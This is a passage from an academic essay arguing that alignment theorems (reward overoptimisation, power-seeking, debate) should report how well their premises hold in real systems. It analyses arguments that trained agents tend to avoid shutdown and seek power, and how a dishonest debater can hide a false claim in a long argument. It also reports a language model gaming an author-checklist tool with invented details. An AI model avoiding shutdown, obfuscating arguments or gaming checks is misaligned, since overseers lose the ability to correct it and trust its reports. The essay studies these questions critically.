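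However, the measured expansion may be too high. The theorem requires the smallest value over all the relevant sets, which is computationally intractable to find. Lang and colleagues instead trained many students on different samples and took the lowest value they saw, so they may have missed a set with a lower value. They call their experiments limited in scope. Results from one dataset and one representation don't show how often expansion holds when one language model teaches another.

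### Agents that violate the premise

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. If the agent's success rate on every goal with up to $n$ steps is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible rate, anyone can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

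$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The proof gives the agent goals it can meet in either of two ways. For example, the agent can aim for a transition to happen at most $r$ times in $n$ attempts, or more than $r$ times. A competent agent picks the more likely option, so the value of $r$ at which it switches gives a rough estimate of the transition's probability.

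Under the formula, the conclusion weakens as the agent gets worse. For $n = 51$ and a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 when $\delta = 0$, 0.14 when $\delta = 0.5$, and 0.32 when $\delta = 0.9$. When $\delta = 0.96$, the limit reaches 0.5, which is no better than guessing one half for every probability.

Richens and colleagues trained agents on different amounts of experience in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee about any of the agents. A simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, with $n$ redefined as the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed low.

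This is good evidence that a low average failure rate can be enough, at least in small environments, but no theorem in the paper covers that case. Measuring the worst case over all goals is also stricter than the proof requires. The proof uses only $n$ particular goals, so the failure rate on those goals would be more informative.

None of these agents was a language model, and the theorem assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't. Anyone who applies either theorem to a commercial AI agent still has to measure how reliably that agent achieves multi-step goals.

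### The three papers scored, and a completed report

| Paper | Degree of satisfaction | Effect of a violation | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Partly: tails of the reward, but not of the error; independence not measured | Partly: opposite results for heavy and light tails, and a counterexample without independence | Yes: two named reward models |
| Lang and colleagues | Yes, though a heuristic may overstate it | Yes: the bound depends on the measured expansion | Yes: one student representation on one dataset |
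| Richens and colleagues | Yes: complete failure on some goals, with average failure also measured | Yes: a formula for the worst case, experiments for the average | Yes: small agents in random environments, no language models |

A premise report for the Goodhart theorems could read as follows.

- Light-tailed error: not measured directly. As a proxy measure, the rewards of Starling 7B-alpha had a tail lighter than exponential on 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. On random tokens the result was ambiguous for Starling and approximately Normal for a Pythia 1.4B reward model. An incomplete search found no cheap, extreme rewards. If the tail of the reward is heavier than exponential, a KL penalty no longer limits the average reward.
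- Independence of error and utility: not measured, and probably false, since heavy optimisation has reduced true utility in other experiments. If it fails, average utility may stop growing or fall below the base model's, even with light-tailed errors that average zero. For jointly Normal utility and error, utility falls if their correlation is below $-\sigma_V/\sigma_X$.
- Scope: two open reward models tested in 2024, on random tokens and short generated texts. Later studies found roughly Normal upper tails for a Nemotron and a Skywork model on ordinary text, but a heavier tail for the Skywork model on text from a policy trained to exploit it. Anyone using another reward model or base model should measure again.

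## Premises that cannot be measured, and premises that need not be

In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts, not by how realistic its assumptions are. He gave the example of an expert billiards player, whose shots an observer can predict by supposing that the player solves equations for the paths of the balls, even though he doesn't. Friedman also discussed the formula for how far an object falls in a given time, which assumes a vacuum. In air, it works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather.

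On this view, nobody needs to measure the premises of a theorem that predicts well. That's reasonable when the theorem has a record of correct predictions for similar systems. But someone who has only dropped balls can't tell from her successes that the free-fall formula will fail for a feather. Many alignment theorems are about systems nobody has built yet, or situations too dangerous to test, so they have no such record.

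### Musgrave's three kinds of premise

In 1981 the philosopher Alan Musgrave replied, in *"Unreal Assumptions" in Economic Theory*, that Friedman had treated three different claims as one. Someone who says "assume there is no air resistance" may mean that air resistance is too small to affect the result noticeably, which is a negligibility assumption. She may mean that the result applies only where there is no air resistance, which is a domain assumption. Or she may be ignoring air resistance to get a first result and planning to add it back later, which is a heuristic assumption.

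The developers of the message filter could make any of these claims about drift, and each would need a different premise report.

| Kind | What the developers claim | What the report needs |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Messages drift too little to matter | The measured drift, or an upper limit on it, and its effect on the 1% ceiling |
| Domain | The guarantee covers only channels without drift | A way to tell which channels those are, and a check of the target system |
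| Heuristic | They are ignoring drift to get a first proof | A statement that the result isn't yet a guarantee, and a plan for relaxing the premise |

A heuristic premise need not be measured immediately. If a theorist intends to replace it next year, measuring precisely how badly it fails may teach her little. A domain premise always needs to be checked before anyone applies the theorem, and there may turn out to be no real system in the domain. Musgrave noted that the same premise can change from one kind to another. For example, a theorist who finds that drift matters may retreat to saying that the theorem was only ever about channels without drift.

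The classification omits tractability assumptions, as Frank Hindriks argued in 2006. Theorists make these because they couldn't solve the problem otherwise. A theorist may have no view on whether the factor such an assumption leaves out is negligible, and no plan for removing the assumption. Many premises in alignment theory are probably like this, and if so, the report should admit it. Otherwise a reader may take "we assume" as a claim that the factor doesn't matter.

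### Why most rewards favour staying on

The power-seeking theorems have several kinds of premises. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines whether an agent needs human-like instincts to seek power, or whether the structure of its environment can be enough.

In their simplest environment, an agent starts by either shutting down permanently, entering a room on the left, or entering a room on the right, and it can never go back. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

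Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Only five states matter to it: shutdown and the two in each room. If their rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order, there are 120 possible orders.

| Best first move | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| Right-hand room | 56 |
| Left-hand room | 30 |
| Shutdown | 28 |
| Tie between the left-hand room and another move | 6 |

Shutdown is the only best move in fewer than a quarter of the orders. The right-hand room does best because, once we relabel the states, it offers every way of spending time that the left-hand room does, and more. Turner and colleagues prove that if one move's options include a copy of another's in this sense, and neither set of states can be reached any other way, then at least as many permutations of the rewards favour the move with more options as favour the other.

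The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by how well an agent can do on average across many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 after shutdown, where it gets a single draw whatever it does. Its power is 2/3 in the right-hand room, where it can choose the larger of two draws. In the left-hand room, a very patient agent has a power of about 0.58.

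Two premises matter most here. The first is that the agent follows an optimal policy. The second is easy to miss because it isn't in the proof. The theorem proves a claim about most permutations of a reward function. To conclude that a trained agent will *probably* avoid shutdown, we must also assume that training is about as likely to produce one permutation as another, and the theorem contains no model of training.

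Turner and colleagues warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to using these theorems to argue that AI systems may permanently disempower humanity. His first objection is that an agent that avoids shutdown or keeps its options open isn't necessarily trying to take over the world. In the theorem's sense of power, an agent that wants to help people or save whales also seeks power, because it wants to be in a good position to achieve its goals. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents would go on to take resources from others, but they present this as a conjecture. So even an excellent measurement of the theorem's premises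 wouldn't establish that AI systems may disempower humanity.

He then replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the two rooms have four between them, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 100 of every 104 permutations. In those cases, a patient agent that can stay in any Dreamland state will go there, so by the same counting argument as before, most agents will choose Dreamland.

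Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender of the theorem with two bad options. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers can remove the danger by offering it to them. If agents would instead treat the dream states as one because they are so similar, then we can't predict what agents will do by counting states, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown also relied on counting states.

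A defender can reply that states should count separately only if an agent could plausibly care about the difference between them. A world where the agent stays on has many more such differences than a hundred ways of counting sheep. I find this reply sensible, but it adds a premise about what agents care about, which would need evidence about trained agents.

Thorstad's main objection is to permutations themselves. He imagines someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making that outcome more likely. Likewise, an agent whose values favour shutdown isn't lucky to have them if its training reliably produces such values. Thorstad calls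 permutations of those values "motivationally inert". An earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), adds that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, whereas the theorems assume almost nothing about designers.

This objection undermines the step from "most" to "probably", but it doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown. To show that, Thorstad needs his own premise that training on reasonably good data gives capable agents roughly acceptable values. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer, refused to consider giving every living person tumours. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do when it can act. Neither side has measured how likely training is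 to produce each kind of goal.

### Turner, Ngo and the spherical cow

Turner and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued online about the optimality premise. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page for brief posts and replies, Ngo wrote that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Evolution, for example, selects humans for reproductive success, but a description of the human best at reproducing would be useless for predicting what real people do.

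Turner answered that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach an optimal policy eventually. He added that optimal behaviour is easier to study than nearly optimal behaviour, so it makes sense to study it first. Ngo replied that hardly any of those proofs apply to neural networks. (Turner had already acknowledged in a footnote that the proven algorithms aren't the ones people use for serious work.)

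Turner then compared his theory to the physicist's spherical cow. He argued that someone who starts with a sphere and works out which differences from a real cow matter is better off than someone who refuses to think about spheres. In Musgrave's terms, he was defending optimality as a heuristic premise. Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon altogether, and that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. In his version of the analogy, the modeller can make the cow a sphere only by giving it infinite weight, which turns it into a black hole. The cow seems to roll downhill, but the hill is actually falling into it.

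They disagree about how the conclusion changes as an agent falls short of optimal. If it changes gradually, studying optimal agents is a good start. But if the optimal agent does well only through strategies that no real agent could find, its behaviour may be no guide to that of an agent that is merely very good.

Turner's best argument needs only an agent good enough to notice that staying on serves its goal, which is a much weaker premise than optimality. For most goals, even a person can think of a better plan than being switched off, so a capable agent probably can too. Researchers could test this in small environments by giving agents various goals and checking whether they find a plan that beats shutdown.

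In a note later added to the exchange, Turner wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and he had been "very wrong", and that not listening was a serious error which had made his work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems were interesting, but as results about agents that plan with goals represented inside them, not about optimal policies for a training reward.

By then, Turner and Tadepalli had also removed the optimality premise from the mathematics. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* notes that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal. It considers many ways of making decisions, including random ones, and replaces optimality with retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choice from one set of actions to another. Optimality therefore did work as a heuristic premise,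 in the sense that a later proof did not need it. However, the newer theorem still relies on counting permutations, so Thorstad's main objection applies to it too.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring the permutation premise closer to real training. They consider only training-compatible goals, meaning reward functions under which the agent's actions in training were optimal. For example, agents were trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the end, so getting the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

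Suppose the trained agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. The agent can receive the reward for shutdown only once, but it can receive the rewards for some other states repeatedly. Under any training-compatible goal that makes it prefer shutdown, shutdown must therefore have a higher reward than any of these repeatable states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the repeatable states gives a new goal under which the agent prefers that state. The new goal still fits the training because neither state appeared in it. If there are $n$ repeatable states, each goal that favours shutdown gives rise to $n$ different goals that don't. So at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

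The swap also works only if the agent is patient enough. If a repeatable state is ten steps away and the agent can then stay there, the discount factor must be above about 0.82.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying premises and say they would like others to relax them and investigate how likely they are to hold. Their list is a good start on a premise report.

- The agent learns a goal during training.
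- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible ones.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get back to any training state from the new situation.

Without the fourth premise, the conclusion can reverse. If every state has a reward of −1, an agent that shuts down receives −1 once, while an agent that stays on receives −1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on forever is then ten times worse for the agent than shutting down. In the environment of Turner and colleagues, the shutdown state gives its reward forever, so subtracting the same amount from every reward makes no difference.

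The proof also seems to need an unlisted premise, that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. If it could have, giving one of them a very high reward might make its actions in training no longer optimal, and then the new goal wouldn't fit. The premise holds in CoinRun, where the agent can't get from a training level to a level with the coin somewhere else.

The second premise, that training picks the goal at random, is the hardest to measure, because researchers can't list the goals a large network might have learned, let alone say how likely each was. They can still work out how much the conclusion depends on it. Suppose that no goal favouring shutdown is more than $w$ times as likely to come out of training as any goal that avoids it. Ignoring ties, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is at least

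$$\frac{n}{n + w}$$

With 99 repeatable states, this is 99% if $w$ is 1, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, 91% if $w$ is 10, and 50% if $w$ is 99. The breakdown value for "the agent will more likely than not avoid shutdown" is therefore $w = n$. A large $n$ does not by itself make this a comfortable margin, because $n$ depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. If she splits one state into a thousand that hardly differ, $n$ rises, and $w$ has to rise with it to describe the same training process. The ratio $w/n$ is therefore more informative than either number alone.

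Some evidence suggests that the random choice is a poor model. In an online discussion of the paper, Turner described a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. A training-compatible goal can involve almost anything outside the training mazes, so a goal picked at random would very rarely send the agent to the top right of a new maze or make it look for cheese there. But the trained network tended to do both. Turner concluded that the premise predicted the results of training poorly, and wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work. Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set can't generally predict a network's behavior in new situations. She argued that it can still predict a tendency to seek power, because staying on and keeping options open would serve most motivations that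 training might produce.

The maze network counts against the premise, but it had no option to shut down. Its learned preferences could make avoiding shutdown either more or less likely than $n/(n+1)$. For small agents, researchers could test the conclusion without measuring the premise, by training several hundred networks from different random initial weights and counting how many choose shutdown in a new situation.

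### Stability in debate

Some premises are about systems that don't exist yet. Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than people do. Two systems argue about an answer and a person judges. One difficulty is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest system breaks a false claim into many plausible steps and nobody can find the flawed step with a reasonable amount of computation.

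*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol designed to deal with this. An AI system called the prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another called the estimator gives each smaller claim a probability. The prover can then challenge one of these estimates, and the debate moves on to that claim. The estimator can cast doubt on an argument without finding the flaw in it. If one of 100 steps is wrong and neither system knows which, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. Multiplied together, these estimates give the whole argument a probability of only 37%. The prover can't show that any particular estimate is too low, because it can't locate the flaw.

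A dishonest estimator can do the same to an honest prover. Even if all 100 steps are true, the estimator can rate each at 99%, and the prover gains little by correcting one estimate by one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability premise. Roughly, the claim must have an argument in which small errors in the steps' probabilities don't much change the conclusion's probability.

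Stability depends on the argument's structure. The table shows the probability of a true conclusion when that conclusion requires every step and the estimator rates each step slightly too low.

| Error in each step | 5 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 99.5% | 90% |
| 1 point | 95% | 37% |
| 5 points | 77% | 0.6% |

If the judge accepts a conclusion when its probability is above 50%, the breakdown value is an error of about 13 percentage points per step for the short argument and about 0.7 for the long one. A long argument could still be stable if it had several independent lines of support, because an error in one line would matter less.

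Researchers could measure some of this today by taking questions with known answers, having current models break them into steps, adjusting the probabilities of the steps slightly and recording how much the conclusion changes. They could also find out which kinds of question tend to have stable arguments. A stable argument found this way shows that the premise holds for that question. If the models find only unstable arguments, a better model might still find a stable one.

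But debate is meant for questions that people can't answer by themselves, argued by systems more capable than today's. In Musgrave's terms, stability is a domain premise, since an honest prover is guaranteed to be able to win only on claims with stable arguments. Nobody can yet check whether the claims that will matter most have such arguments. Their arguments may be less stable than those for today's test questions, because harder questions may need longer chains of reasoning.

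### What to report without a measurement

Researchers who can't measure a premise can measure and report a proxy for it, as Kwa and colleagues did when they used reward scores because they couldn't observe the true utility. For debate, the proxy would be stability on questions with known answers. Researchers should explain why they expect the proxy to track the premise and when it might not.

They can also publish a breakdown value without a measured value to compare it with. Economists do this for parallel trends, which nobody can test once a policy has begun. The number gives critics something definite to dispute, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is safe. Someone who accepts Thorstad's view of training, for example, could argue that $w$ is far larger than $n$.

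A third possibility is to state a judgement and the reasons for it. For example, a report could describe Krakovna and Kramar's second premise as "probably false, since a maze-solving network generalised in ways that a random choice would make very unlikely; effect on shutdown unknown". The report should also say who made the judgement and what evidence would change it. A judgement is weaker than a measurement. People who want the theorem to apply may also judge generously, so outside reviewers of the kind Barnett and Thiergart propose would help.

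Finally, theorists can label a result as illustrative. Turner and colleagues' small environment shows that an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown without any human-like instinct for survival. This one example is enough, without any measurement, to refute the claim that only such an instinct could produce this behaviour. But the label rules out citing the theorem as evidence that a particular system, or most future systems, will resist being switched off. The label should be in the abstract, because readers who cite a theorem second-hand may never reach the limitations section.

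## Why alignment papers rarely report this, and whether they should

Alignment papers seem to seldom contain anything like a premise report, though this impression isn't based on a count. The difficulty of measurement doesn't fully explain the omission, because a theorist who can't measure a premise can still publish a breakdown value or a reasoned judgement. In psychology and neighbouring fields, researchers have counted how often papers mention checks on statistical premises, and one team watched people analyse data to find out why they skip these checks.

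### Watching 30 researchers analyse data

For *Are assumptions of well-known statistical techniques checked, and why (not)?*, Hoekstra, Kiers and Johnson (2012) gave 30 doctoral students from Dutch psychology departments six invented data sets and asked them to treat the data as their own. Two sets called for a t test, two for linear regression and two for analysis of variance, which compares the averages of several groups. The standard versions of all three methods assume Normal, equally spread errors. One data set clearly violated Normality, and another clearly violated equal spread. The students thought aloud while an observer noted what they selected in the software.

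The students correctly checked for Normality in 12% of the analyses and for equal spread in 23%. The scoring was lenient, since comparing the groups' standard deviations in the output could count as a check of equal spread. The students also knew that someone was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. Hoekstra and colleagues then used a questionnaire to examine four possible reasons for not checking.

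| Possible reason | What the students' answers showed |
|---|---|
| They didn't know the premise | True of a majority |
| They didn't know how to check it | Only a minority could name a correct method |
| They thought a violation wouldn't matter | Most didn't give this reason, and many didn't know whether it mattered |
| They didn't know what to do about a violation | Only a minority could name an acceptable remedy, and most had never looked for one |

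The best reason to skip a check is knowing that the method tolerates violations of the premise, but most students didn't claim to know this. Hoekstra and colleagues conclude that the students skipped checks from lack of knowledge rather than by deliberate choice. That fits the answers, though a student who knew about a premise could also have skipped the check out of habit.

### Counts of published papers

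Hoekstra and colleagues also looked at 50 recent articles in *Psychological Science* that used at least one of these methods. They cite earlier counts by Keselman and others (1998) and Osborne (2008). In *Regression assumptions in clinical psychology research practice*, Ernst and Albers (2017) went through 893 papers published in 12 journals in 2013 and found 172 that used linear regression.

| Who counted | Papers | What the papers reported |
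|---|---|---|
| Keselman and others | 61 | 11% mentioned Normality, 8% equal spread, 5% both |
| Osborne | 96 | 8% reported checking premises |
| Hoekstra and colleagues | 50 | 6% discussed Normality or equal spread |
| Ernst and Albers | 172 | 2% were clear and correct about their checks, 6% clear but incorrect, 92% unclear |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the criteria differ. A higher estimate comes from Hu and Plonsky's *Statistical assumptions in L2 research*, which reviews six years of papers in two journals on second-language learning. According to Shatz, their work suggests that under 25% of studies in fields such as linguistics, psychology and education report any checks, and many of those reports are incomplete.

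Shatz points out that a count of papers can't show whether researchers skipped the checks or made them without reporting them. The Dutch students' behaviour suggests that skipping them is common.

A paper can report a check and still have checked the wrong thing. Only 13 of the papers that Ernst and Albers read were clear about their checks, and ten of those contained a mistake. The usual mistake was to check whether a variable was normally distributed, when the premise is about the errors. Alignment theorists could easily do something similar, because the quantity in the theorem is often harder to observe than a similar one. Kwa and colleagues openly made such a substitution when they measured rewards instead of errors.

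### Possible reasons in alignment theory

Theorists probably have a different main problem from the students, because a theorist has to know her premises to write the proof, although she may not know how to measure them. Several other reasons for not reporting how well the premises hold seem plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

There is some evidence that publication venues discourage reporting. NeurIPS doesn't expect experiments in theory papers, so a theorist gains little by measuring how well her premises hold, and an unfavourable result may hurt her chances of acceptance. For *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) consulted 30 researchers in and around machine learning about the limitations of their work. More than half raised the fear that disclosing limitations would get a paper rejected. One person included only three or four limitations per paper, partly for this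 reason. Another said reviewers might reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many.

In its 2024 checklist, NeurIPS acknowledges that authors may fear being penalised for honesty about their paper's limitations. It promises to instruct reviewers not to do this, but some authors may not trust the promise.

It is a conjecture that fear of rejection keeps alignment theorists from measuring how well their premises hold, because none of this evidence is directly about them. Smith and colleagues recruited mainly through social media, and only one of their 26 interviewees worked on learning theory. That person readily accepted that premises are limitations, and defined a limitation as "when the assumptions are removed, your stuff doesn't work anymore".

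Some interviewees blamed page limits. Page limits can't fully explain this in psychology, since most journals let authors put extra material online and none of the regression papers that Ernst and Albers read referred to such material for assumption checks. A three-sentence premise report would fit in most papers anyway.

Measuring and proving also take different skills. A mathematician may never have trained a network, and an engineer who trains them may not know which quantity a proof uses. There is weak evidence from psychology that such differences in skill affect reporting. In one journal, 11 of 15 papers using meta-regression, a method for comparing results across studies, tested at least some of its premises. Only 28 of the 172 ordinary regression papers gave any indication of what the researchers had checked. Ernst and Albers think this is because teams that do meta-analyses usually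 include a statistician. For alignment this explanation remains conjecture, and one small team has both proved theorems about low logit rank and measured it in five models.

Many premises have no agreed measure. Heavy tails, for example, had none when Kwa and colleagues tested reward models. Nobody has shown that missing measures stop theorists from reporting, but one of Smith and colleagues' interviewees said that machine learning researchers kept asking for a "Richter scale" for the severity of limitations. A breakdown value gives theorists something similar.

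Some theorems are about systems that nobody has built, so the theorists who prove them might naturally think that measuring today's models is irrelevant. This is also conjecture, and it can't explain why papers leave out breakdown values, which a theorist can work out without a model.

Finally, alignment researchers often scrutinise premises in online comments after a paper is finished. For example, one theorist posted a summary of two papers. The first treats alignment as a communication problem, in which $N$ agents exchange messages until they roughly agree about $M$ objectives in a world with $D$ distinguishable states. Under certain conditions on the messages, the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to $MN^2D$.

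A commenter asked when anyone could make $D$ small in practice. Another suggested that a model might learn most of the information about human values from its training text. The theorist answered that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter replied that some bits are much easier to get than others, since 30 trillion tokens of training text already contain about $10^{15}$ of them.

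The value of $D$ largely determines how worrying the theorem is. With two agents and ten objectives, and ignoring constant factors, a state consisting of 30 yes-or-no facts gives $D = 2^{30}$ and a bound of about 43 billion bits, a tiny fraction of the training text. With 50 such facts, the bound is about 45 times the size of the training text. The exchange ended without an estimate of $D$ for any particular model.

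The second paper proves that an agent will accept correction if it ranks several safety goals strictly above its task. One commenter agreed that the mathematics worked, but said the challenge was getting an actual AI to judge those goals one step at a time, as the construction requires. Remarks like this belong in a premise report. The evidence from the maze-solving network against Krakovna and Kramar's premise about random goals also came up in an online discussion.

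These exchanges show that alignment researchers care whether a theorem's premises hold. Comments may be taking the place of reports in the papers, but this is conjecture. If so, people who read only the paper, or a company's citation of it, miss the most useful criticism.

### Whether rules change what authors do

In 1999, a task force of the American Psychological Association told researchers to make sure that the premises of their analyses were reasonable for the data. Fourteen years later, 144 of the 172 regression papers didn't indicate which premises, if any, had been checked. The advice plainly didn't make reporting normal. It may have helped a little, but we can't tell from these figures because the 1998 count used different criteria.

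A mandatory checklist is a stronger measure than advice. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that NeurIPS tested at its 2024 conference to help authors comply with its checklist. Volunteers sent in their papers and draft answers before the deadline, and GPT-4 compared each of the 15 answers with the paper and suggested improvements. One draft answer stated, correctly, that the paper contained no theory. The feedback confirmed this but still suggested outlining the assumptions behind the paper's statistical models.

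The tool received 234 submissions of 184 different papers. Of the 63 people who answered a survey afterwards, about 70% found it useful and about 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. When asked what they would change, more described improving their checklist answers than the paper itself. Fourteen said they would explain their answers better, and six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. At most two mentioned the discussion of limitations.

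Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases. They changed at least one explanation in 39 of these and at least one answer (for example, from "no" to "yes") in 22. More than half of the changed explanations at least doubled in length, though a longer explanation doesn't necessarily mean a better paper. Goldberg and colleagues don't claim that the tool caused the changes, because there was no comparison group and authors revise their papers before a deadline anyway.

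They then tested how easily someone could cheat. Another language model rewrote the explanations over three rounds, using the tool's feedback but leaving the papers unchanged. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewritten answers included an invented description of the hardware and a placeholder link to code that didn't exist, and the tool accepted both. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that the tool could help authors but might be a poor substitute for human review.

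If NeurIPS added a line about measured premises, authors could likewise fill it with confident prose. A number is harder to fake if authors must also publish the code and inputs, because a reviewer can rerun the measurement, though someone has to do so at least occasionally.

Software defaults may change behaviour more than rules do. The only significance test that Hoekstra and colleagues saw the students use on a premise was Levene's test of equal spread, which the students' software printed automatically beside every t test. The students often used the result to choose between two versions of the t test, which Zimmerman advises against. So a default can spread both a check and a bad way of using it. A training library that recorded the convexity ratio after every run would probably produce many more measurements than a checklist would, but its designers would have to consider how people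 will use the number.

### The argument for a norm

The argument that theorists should publish premise reports has four steps.

1. A theorem gives a reason to believe something about a real system only if its premises hold well enough there.
2. Someone can measure how well they hold, or put a limit on the violation.
3. Readers would use the result.
4. The benefit is greater than the cost.

The first step is the strongest, and people who defend theorems in alignment accept it. In an online discussion of why the field needs theorems, one researcher argued that a proof could still apply when a system grows, meets unfamiliar situations or gives rise to successors, and that perhaps only rigorous arguments can do all of this. The researcher added that this depends on the premises describing real systems well, which is a non-trivial condition, and later wrote that theorists would need robust empirical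 verification of the premises to keep their theorems connected to reality.

One can object that a theorem may be valuable even if its premises are false. The proof of Richens and colleagues' theorem suggested a method of extracting a world model from an agent, and the method worked even on agents that violated the theorem's premise. Other participants in the discussion doubted that theory matters so much, since people gambled for thousands of years before anyone worked out probability theory. They would rather find ways to build AI systems in stages and learn from mistakes. These are good reasons not to demand a report for every theorem, and to test a conclusion directly where that is safe. They don't help someone who cites a theorem as her reason for believing that a particular system is safe, because she is relying on the theorem's premises.

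The second step fails for some premises, such as those about randomly chosen goals and stable arguments in debate. Theorems are most attractive where experiments can't settle a question, and in those cases often nobody can check the premises either.

Theorists can partly address this problem through their choice of premises. The defender of theorems proposed starting with the weakest premises that describe the world, testing the first simple results, and building further theorems on the results that pass. This would help when a premise can be tested in small systems and there is reason to expect it to hold in larger ones. For other premises, a reporting norm would have to allow "not measured" as an answer.

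The evidence for the third step is mixed. Medical researchers adopted the E-value, but few of the papers that used it concluded that confounding threatened their main findings. Researchers can also mention a weakness only to dismiss it. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work that describes this as one of three common styles of writing about limitations, along with begging reviewers for forgiveness and considering how a weakness affects the findings.

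Specialists do use published numbers, as Lee and colleagues did when they corrected old economics papers. Kwa and colleagues published tail estimates, which gave later researchers something specific to criticise. Premise reports would therefore probably help other researchers, even if they had little effect on casual readers. It is less clear whether a company's safety team would act on an unfavourable report, and psychology and economics offer no direct evidence on this.

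The fourth step depends on how much the norm demands, because a strict version could discourage early theory. Someone with a new mathematical framework may have no model to test and no budget for one, and a reviewer could use the missing measurement as an excuse to reject the paper. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees worried that speculative warnings in general can discourage useful work for years before anyone tests whether the danger was real. Junior researchers may be especially vulnerable, since two people in the study said their advisers had told them they listed too many limitations.

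Most of this burden disappears if the theorist and the people who apply the theorem divide the work. The theorist knows which quantities the proof uses, so she can say what to measure and how the conclusion weakens when the premises hold only approximately, without running experiments. Those who apply the theorem then measure these quantities in their own systems.

Suppose that measuring one theorem's premises takes four weeks, and that five theorems in every hundred are ever applied, each to one system. For a hundred theorems, the measuring would take 400 weeks if every theorist had to do it, but 20 weeks if only the people who apply the theorems did. Those people would also be measuring the systems the theorems are applied to. But a company has a motive to choose a flattering measure, so it helps if the theorist has already specified which measure to use and an outsider can repeat the work.

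The requirement could be narrower still. Hoekstra and colleagues support a proposal to make authors describe their checks when a method isn't robust to violations of its assumptions. Similarly, alignment papers could be required to measure how well a premise holds only when a plausible violation could overturn the theorem's conclusion.

A harder objection to answer is that these reports can falsely reassure readers, because one impressive number can distract them from a premise that nobody measured. If Kwa and colleagues had reported only that rewards looked light-tailed, a reader could have concluded that a KL penalty was safe, although the premise of independence was probably false. Requiring a separate line for every premise would prevent this, but researchers could still publish only favourable measurements, as economists can with F statistics, unless they committed to a measurement in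 advance.

Such reporting would also miss a premise that nobody noticed. In the discussion of why the field needs theorems, one participant imagined a team with a machine-checked proof that its training process will produce a safe AI. The proof assumes that training follows a smooth path, but a real computer updates the weights in discrete steps. At a point where the path could go either way, one step takes the model in the wrong direction, and the resulting AI kills everyone. The contractors might also forget part of the training schedule and add it back too late. The defender of theorems replied that this team had done theory badly by building too much before testing anything.

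Both are partly right. Testing simple results first would probably reveal the problem with the step size, and reporting the real optimiser and learning rate would give reviewers a chance to notice it. But if the team forgot to carry out part of the planned schedule, someone would find the mistake only by checking the training run itself. So the team would need to measure the finished system as well as the small ones it used to test the theory, and to stop if the results disagreed.
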